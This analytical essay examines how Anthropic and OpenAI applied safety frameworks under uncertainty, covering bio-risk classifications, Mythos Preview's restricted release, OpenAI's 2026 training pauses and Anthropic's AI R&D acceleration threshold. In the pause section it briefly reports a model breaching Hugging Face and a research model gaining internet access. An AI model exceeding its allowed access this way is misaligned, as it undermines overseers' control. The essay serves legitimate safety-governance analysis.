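| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the average, as with Sonnet 3.7 |
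| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 |

One virology result was high enough to suggest danger, but those on the weapons questions showed no progress. Anthropic considered the weapons results unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

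Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put the burden on staff to show that the stronger safeguards were unnecessary, so their doubts were enough to require them. Yet Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also describes the policy as allowing the company to err on the side of caution. The difference between requiring and allowing the safeguards would matter more for a company that preferred not to add them.

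Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that copying them out at the limited speed gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic kept the smaller Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 after measuring a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial, although it had tested an earlier version that was probably less capable.

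Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Later evidence, including the laboratory trial with beginners, did not establish whether it was.

### OpenAI's High classification for biology, 2025

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach its High level. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors to o3 to reach that level, but the company gave no exact timeframe.

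A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, though the company acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on the 350 virology questions. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours testing a version without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

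*ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that the agent performed similarly to models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below High. OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it. This is a good reason not to wait for a dramatic jump, but it also means that OpenAI could probably have defended moving to High one model earlier or later.

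Before releasing the agent, OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added two stages of monitoring to all of its traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then judges whether the answer is safe to show. One OpenAI employee said that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's classification of the agent a significant step.

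OpenAI repeated the decision in the *GPT-5* system card, in almost the same words. It was still "treating" new models as High when it later released *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, which it tested on laboratory protocols.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview clearly showed a large improvement in hacking, but not how much harm the model would do if anyone could use it. The model solved every task in Cybench, so that benchmark could no longer measure how much stronger it was than its predecessors.

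Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the company withheld the model from general release because of the large increase in its capabilities. Anthropic instead gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, says the company restricted the model because of its hacking ability, not because the Responsible Scaling Policy required it.

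Anthropic had considered this kind of response earlier. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without setting a threshold, and mentioned tiered access and phased releases as possible safeguards. In 2026 the public's protection therefore depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Another company with the same policy could have released the model to everyone without breaking a rule.

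Epoch AI's later comparison supported the concern about hacking, at least for exploiting known flaws.

### OpenAI's training pauses and safety cases, 2026

OpenAI began restricting its research systems after one of its models breached Hugging Face. It first paused work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

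On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI applied its framework's rule for Critical models before it had established that Astra was one. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could take actions.

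OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company gave both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results as reasons, so it is impossible to say how much it would have paused for the tests alone. It reported great cost and delays to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited expert estimates that computing for the breach investigation alone had cost $4 million to $15 million.

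On September 1, 25 days after taking its precaution, OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. This is the only one of the four cases in which a company took a precaution and later found that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety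 cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release.

A safety case for the next stage of training still contains a forecast, because it covers a model that will be more capable than the one developers can test. But developers have to state their argument before training continues, and reviewers can reject it.

### What the decisions have in common

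| Decision | What the tests left open | Rule the company applied | State of the safeguards | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Whether it could significantly help people with basic training make a weapon | Treat a model as over the threshold unless staff can show otherwise | Ready, after trials on an earlier model | Still ambiguous |
| High for ChatGPT agent | Whether it could meaningfully help a beginner | Safeguards before release at High | Ready, with early versions already in use on o3 | Later models treated the same way |
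| Limited access to Mythos Preview | How much harm general access would cause | Judgement, with no policy requirement | Access limited to selected partners | A real jump in exploiting flaws, less clear in finding them |
| Pauses in work on Astra | Whether it had reached Critical | Safeguards during development at Critical | Incomplete, so some work stopped | Astra met the threshold |

In each case, the company relied heavily on a comparison with its earlier models. It did not know exactly what level of capability would be dangerous, but it could see that the new model was better at relevant tasks. Such comparisons are quick and fairly easy to make, but they may lead a company to accept a series of small improvements, each of which looks safe compared with the last. Anthropic calls this a "frog-boiling effect" in its system card for Opus 4, and OpenAI tried to avoid it in its reasoning about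 ChatGPT agent.

The companies also made the final decisions themselves, even when outside experts had done some of the testing. These four cases can't show how often companies are cautious. Companies usually announce it when they restrict a model, but a company that wrongly decides a model is safe may never find out or may say little about it.

### Does precaution remove the need for forecasts?

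Precautionary activation lets a company decide to apply safeguards when tests are inconclusive, without predicting when a model will become dangerous. But preparing those safeguards in time still requires such a prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI could add biological safeguards quickly in 2025 because they had already built them.

Anthropic had committed to protecting its next top model before it had the test results, and had offered outside researchers rewards for defeating the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent drew on more than a year of work. Staff at both companies had predicted that they would soon need these protections. This forecast was easier than most of those in the company frameworks because it did not require an exact date. Still, a company that expected no danger for another five years would have had little reason to develop the protections.

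Astra shows what happens when preparation is incomplete. In December 2025, OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a high cyber risk and was strengthening its defences, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. Eight months later, it had a model that might be Critical, but many of its research systems did not meet the security standard that such a model required. It had to stop some of its work because it could not put the missing protections in place immediately.

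Precaution gives a company extra time only if its tests become inconclusive well before its models become dangerous. Companies have been uncertain about their models' biological capabilities for more than 18 months, long enough to build many safeguards. The uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days, and the model may have had the critical ability throughout. A company that needs six months to secure its systems can't rely on such a short warning, so it has to start earlier based on a forecast or be willing to stop.

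A company that adopts one level's safeguards as a precaution must still judge whether the model has reached the next level. Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to determine that the model did not need ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. The model scored clearly below the danger level on four of six computational biology tasks, and an expert who questioned it for two days thought it was unlikely to give specialists a worrying amount of help. Anthropic was confident that ASL-4 was unnecessary, but similar uncertainty will recur as models approach that level.

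### When every new model gets the same label

If a company treats every new model as High as a precaution, without ever confirming that one is High, readers can't tell whether the newest model is much more dangerous than the first. Staff may also stop looking for the real threshold, because crossing it would no longer change what they have to do. Outsiders can't easily check the protections on these models either. The AI Lab Watch post describes OpenAI's security standard as so vague that a claim to meet it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

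The usual defence is that a threshold mainly serves to trigger safeguards, which work whether or not anyone has proved the danger. When Anthropic reran a set of biology prompts on Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. The company expected only moderate extra computing costs and said that wrongful refusals would affect a narrow range of requests. It also created exemptions for trusted researchers. Given these limited drawbacks, it makes sense to keep the safeguards until there is good evidence that they are unnecessary.

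How much a doubt disrupts a company's work may also help explain how long it lasts. OpenAI was losing research time while Astra's status was uncertain, so it had a strong reason to finish testing. A company that can keep selling a model with biological filters has less reason to pay for a large laboratory trial, even if the result would be valuable to others.

This defence is convincing for people using the company's own products but weaker for governments and DNA suppliers, who also have to plan for stolen models and for models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. They need to know whether the ability is real and how soon it will spread, and they can't learn either from a precautionary label.

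## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a conclusion it based on future models and its overall rate of progress. In the four earlier cases, companies acted on inconclusive tests of models they had already built, whereas here a forecast was enough to meet the threshold. Most of the evidence is confidential, but an outside evaluator had seen much of it days before the disclosure.

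### What has to double

AI R&D acceleration is faster AI progress caused by AI systems doing part of the research and engineering. It concerns Anthropic because it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner than anyone has planned for.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress in overall capabilities. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

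To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The historical baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The no-AI baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly to research.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Because progress compounds, an 18-fold rise would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

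Doubling researchers' productivity achieves much less than this. AI assistance for researchers improves a company's algorithms but doesn't give it more chips. If training compute still triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year for a combined 81-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to make researchers nine times as productive to triple it. Combining her model with Anthropic's example gives:

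overall speed-up = (1 + √L) ÷ 2

Here L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output.

| Researchers' output | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These figures are rough, but they show why a company's staff can feel transformed by AI while its models improve only somewhat faster.

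### How the wording changed between February and July

Anthropic introduced the doubling test in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. When it released version 3.1 in April, Anthropic said that readers had found the definition unclear and that the new one did not significantly change the substance. But in its change log, Anthropic mentioned "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 had no listed changes to the threshold, but version 3.2 changed what might happen after it is crossed by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

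Version 3.4, in July, clarified that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without Anthropic considering the threshold crossed. Suppose the usual sources of progress are running out, and without AI a company would now improve its models at half its old rate. If AI doubles that rate, progress returns to its old pace and might simply continue there. Anthropic wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models.

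That is reasonable to look for, but a company in this example could depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold. The change also ruled out one way of crossing it. It came a week before July 15, and Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models as of that date.

### The February report and the staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. Its evidence included tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of this evidence was not public.

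METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with its argument. In its original review, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied mainly on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests. It also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, a possibility that became the central issue by November.

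METR had good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In a trial it ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

That result is now out of date, because it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how much AI speeds up developers. The trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI helped. METR (2026) later wrote that the worst problem with surveys of this kind is that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately. It still considers surveys useful alongside randomised trials, which are very expensive,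 and data on everyday use, which suffer from selection effects.

Anthropic's later productivity figures had similar problems. After the company reported a fourfold gain among staff using Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. Even if the fourfold figure was accurate, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast under the formula above.

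Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but introduces other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if each line is as useful as before and the code is no more verbose. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Doubling output would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is still far from the threshold.

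### August: just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. The company rated the risk from automated research as "low", although models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company wrote it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

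In the public version, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had been important in sustaining the faster pace.

Anthropic's estimate was much closer to the threshold in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

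The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a company at 1.3. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An estimate that close to 2 should have prompted readers to ask what Anthropic would do if it crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the "early warning threshold". The threshold is an early warning because progress at double speed is mainly a sign of greater acceleration to come. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned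 toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. These researchers had the best access, but they were still unsure nearly four months after July 15.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation. From mid-August to late October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, who conducted roughly 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

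The investigators saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. They didn't ask to test those models. Anthropic also gave them the date each model became available to most employees, so they could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The AI Futures Project soon brought its own forecasts forward because of this finding.

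The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable modeling choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

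The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff reported that Anthropic's best internal model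 made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the policy's requirement that a continuing trend should lead to even faster progress. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

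Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that it had drawn on redacted material but not what the material showed. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

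Few forecasters had expected an acceleration this soon. In 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). A doubling at one company doesn't settle whether this will happen, but it makes those forecasts look low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

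### Other ways to draw the trend

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on when the new trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic's own figures showed this in April, when it released Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth in AECI rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The larger figure mostly reflects one unusually strong model. Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was back near the old trend.

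The unreleased models in METR's graph continued to improve at the faster rate, which is evidence against Mythos Preview being a one-time jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz considers a one-time jump, with no change in the underlying pace, a valid reading of the public models alone.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a reading between these two, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing ten weeks for staff to start benefiting from an early version of Mythos Preview raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. If so, Anthropic probably hadn't crossed the threshold in July but may have done so by October.

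Part of the recent acceleration could be temporary. The smaller Opus models' scores have recently been rising by 34.8 points a year, by dprkay's estimate, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At that rate, the Opus models would soon overtake the larger ones, so the two trends can't both last. Anthropic may be training Opus models on the output of Mythos models, in which case the Opus models would catch up quickly and then improve more slowly.

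Cost may also limit further acceleration. dprkay cites OpenAI figures showing that AI spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day in August. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, it could afford only a few more doublings.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

On November 6, four days before Anthropic announced its determination, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasoned that the policy sets the threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress plausibly caused by AI, that Anthropic's models had improved at twice the earlier pace for a year, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued.

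Cotra also checked whether the claimed effect on researchers was believable. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she estimates that AI must have multiplied researchers' output by about four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so she thinks the multiplier may now need to be around ten, close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls. She compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

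This agreement is only weak support. If staff overestimated their gains by a factor of three, the true gain would be fourfold, and overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. An error that large is quite possible, given how badly the developers in METR's 2025 study misjudged their own speed.

The policy compares progress with what Anthropic could have expected without AI, and this baseline is a bigger problem for Cotra's argument. METR's central estimates are that progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. If those are right, other factors, such as hiring, would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Actual progress would then be about 1.7 times the no-AI rate (2 ÷ 1.2), which is short of a doubling. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double the no-AI rate.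 That figure is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

Anthropic could answer that the policy requires automation to explain only a substantial part of the doubling. People who agree on every number can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold in October, depending on how strictly they read the policy. Two rewordings in five months did not remove this ambiguity.

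The historical baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, so METR's comparison may make the later increase look larger than it would against Anthropic's fastest earlier period.

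### Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had been rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that the model's card lists the critical levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

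This is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently and they measure progress on different indexes. But it shows that AI can write most of the code without visibly accelerating progress. If AI had doubled researchers' output at Google DeepMind, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast according to the formula above, and noise in benchmark scores could easily hide a change that small.

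The company's own account was less clear a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI helping to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress overall if other sources of progress were slowing, and Anthropic would not count that as crossing its threshold either.

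### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic announced its determination in documents it had to file before selling shares to the public. The table shows its position over two weeks, based on the passages Zinner compares.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
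| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements, made a day apart, can both be true because they assess different things. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, which it thought was not close to replacing its research staff. In the filing, it assessed the pace of progress across all its models, including future ones. Suppose a company is improving its models 1.8 times as fast as before and expects to reach 2.3 times next year. Its current models have not doubled the pace of progress, but the company has met the threshold because it expects a doubling.

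In the second amendment, Anthropic also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it did not add a statement that one had. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed the policy there could easily have missed the news. Investors received it because companies selling shares must legally disclose important risks.

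### What the determination required

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. The policy's clearest new duty concerns outside review. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes the model crosses the research threshold. When a Risk Report covers such a model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

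It is unclear whether the November determination triggers this duty. The policy applies the duty to particular models, but Anthropic said it was relying on future models for the determination and had just written that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one, and might not cover any model that Anthropic considers highly capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request a review, though Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one for the August report.

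The policy's two promises to delay development depend on competitors. One applies when no competitor is close behind. The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then have to match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay its own work until it could. Strong evidence about every competitor is hard to get, so neither promise is likely to cause a delay soon.

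The remaining measures are company plans. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to check its models regularly for dangerous goals, improve internal testing of its safeguards, and pursue ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it announced its determination. Starting early was sensible because such research may take years.

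Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. They say a developer at this threshold should argue strongly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. In the November 10 filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. A threshold based on expectation gives a company extra time, but the company loses some of that time if it decides on its response only after meeting the threshold.

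### What an expectation gains and what outsiders cannot check

Benchmark trends show an acceleration late because researchers do the work months before the models appear. Suppose research starts moving twice as fast in January, the first models that benefit arrive in June, and the company needs another six months of results to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model. A rule based only on observation would take effect in December. By then, the company would have made nearly two years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which suggests that this problem is realistic.

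Acting on an expectation avoids much of that delay, but outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a trend. METR saw forecasts of a future model's performance, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing them. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The policy also doesn't define "expect", so readers can't tell whether Anthropic considers a doubling almost certain or only slightly more likely than not. Outsiders therefore won't be able to tell how wrong the forecast was if progress slows in 2027.

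This secrecy would matter more if Anthropic had a stronger reason to avoid the threshold. The company could announce that it had met the threshold without having to stop any work. If meeting the threshold had required a six-month pause, Anthropic could have avoided the pause by lowering its private forecast slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9, and outsiders could not have shown that the change was unjustified.

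Anthropic could let others check its forecast without revealing its research methods by recording an expected AECI score and a date with METR, which would publish the forecast and the result after that date. AECI would rise by about 8 points in six months at the old rate, and by about 15 at double that rate. A single score might be too noisy to test a forecast, but several forecasts would show whether the company's expectations are reliable enough to use as a trigger.

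## Which commitments still work when the forecast is wrong

Anthropic may be wrong about the acceleration it expects, and other companies will have to act on forecasts that are at least as doubtful. The harm from a bad forecast depends partly on how early a company starts building safeguards and partly on how much it must know to keep its commitments.

### How early to start

Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and a company's median forecast is that a dangerous model will arrive in 14 months. (METR's November doubling time gave 14 months for reaching a time horizon of one working month.) The company could wait until month 5 to start building and still finish on the expected date.

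If the forecast error is log-normal, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the model has about a 16 percent chance of arriving before month 7 and the same chance of arriving after month 28. A factor of two is a fair guess, since using the older seven-month doubling time moves the forecast arrival from month 14 to month 27.

chance of being late = Φ(ln(month the safeguard is ready ÷ 14) ÷ ln 2)

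Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. A company that starts now will be ready in month 9, which is 0.64 standard deviations below the median, so its chance of being late is about 26 percent. The last column of the table shows what happens if models typically arrive after only 60 percent of the forecast time.

| Plan | Safeguard ready | Chance of being late | Chance of being late if forecasts are too slow |
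|---|---|---|---|
| Start in month 5 | Month 14 | 50% | 77% |
| Start now | Month 9 | 26% | 54% |
| Start now with half the work already done | Month 4.5 | 5% | 18% |

The 50 percent risk from waiting until month 5 includes a 7 percent chance that the model arrives before anyone has started work.

A company that wants to keep the risk to 5 percent has to start much earlier. In a bell curve, 5 percent of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so:

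median forecast needed = 9 × 2^1.645 ≈ 28 months

If models typically arrive after 60 percent of the forecast time, the company has to start work on a safeguard when the median forecast is about 47 months away. Nobody can forecast AI capabilities well almost four years ahead, so in practice the company should start now on any safeguard it expects to need within that time.

A company whose median forecast is already 14 months away can't start earlier, but it can benefit from work it has already done. Halving the remaining work reduces the risk of being late to 5 percent, which is a good reason to begin with protections that help against many threats, such as security for model weights. Better forecasting helps less, because starting now would still leave a 14 percent chance of being late if one standard deviation were a factor of 1.5 instead of two.

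The company can also hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. If it starts work on the safeguard now, it has a 26 percent chance of needing a pause, lasting 2.8 months on average. If it starts in month 5, the chance rises to 50 percent and the average pause to 5.3 months. A promise to halt is therefore likely to delay a company much less if it prepares early.

### Eight kinds of commitment

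The next table sorts commitments by what a company has to know to keep them. It uses the same nine-month safeguard and 14-month forecast. The middle columns show what happens if models become dangerous twice as fast as forecast, half as fast, or without anyone noticing.

| Commitment | What the company must know | Twice as fast (month 7) | Half as fast (month 28) | Unnoticed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
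| Fixed date: have the safeguard ready by month 14 | When models will become dangerous | 7 months late | 14 months early | The safeguard still arrives on its date | An idle safeguard if progress is slow |
| Measured threshold: start building when tests show the danger | Whether today's model is dangerous | 9 months late | 9 months late | Work never starts | A long pause, or a long time without protection |
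| Threshold with a buffer worth nine months of growth at the forecast pace | How fast models will improve after the warning | 4.5 months late | 9 months early | Works only if the buffer is larger than the testing error | False alarms |
| Safeguards on by default until staff rule out the danger | Enough to be confident that a model is safe | Protected, if the safeguard already exists | Protected, with needless refusals | Protected, unless staff wrongly rule out the danger | Early building work and refused requests |
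| Reviews every six months | Nothing about timing | Twice as much growth between reviews | More reviews than necessary | Another chance to notice every six months | Staff time |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Whether the model is a significant advance | Some extra time, though a large jump can still outrun the safeguard | A delay with less benefit | More time for testers to find the danger | Slower research |
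| Tested ability to halt | That something is wrong | A pause until the safeguard is ready | Rarely used | No help until someone notices | Drills, and lost time when used |
| Disclosure duties | What current models can do | Earlier warning for outsiders, but no direct protection | Some unnecessary reporting | Outsiders may see what staff missed | Competitors learn more |

If safeguards take nine months to build, a company that waits for a test result before starting will have them nine months late however fast capabilities advance, so a better forecast would not help it. The original if-then commitments dealt with this by combining a measured threshold with a promise to halt. Without that promise, crossing the threshold only shows that the safeguards are late.

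Of the commitments in the table, only fixed dates and default safeguards can protect people from an undetected danger. Default safeguards are better because they don't depend on choosing the right date. But developers still have to start them early, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their biological safeguards in 2025.

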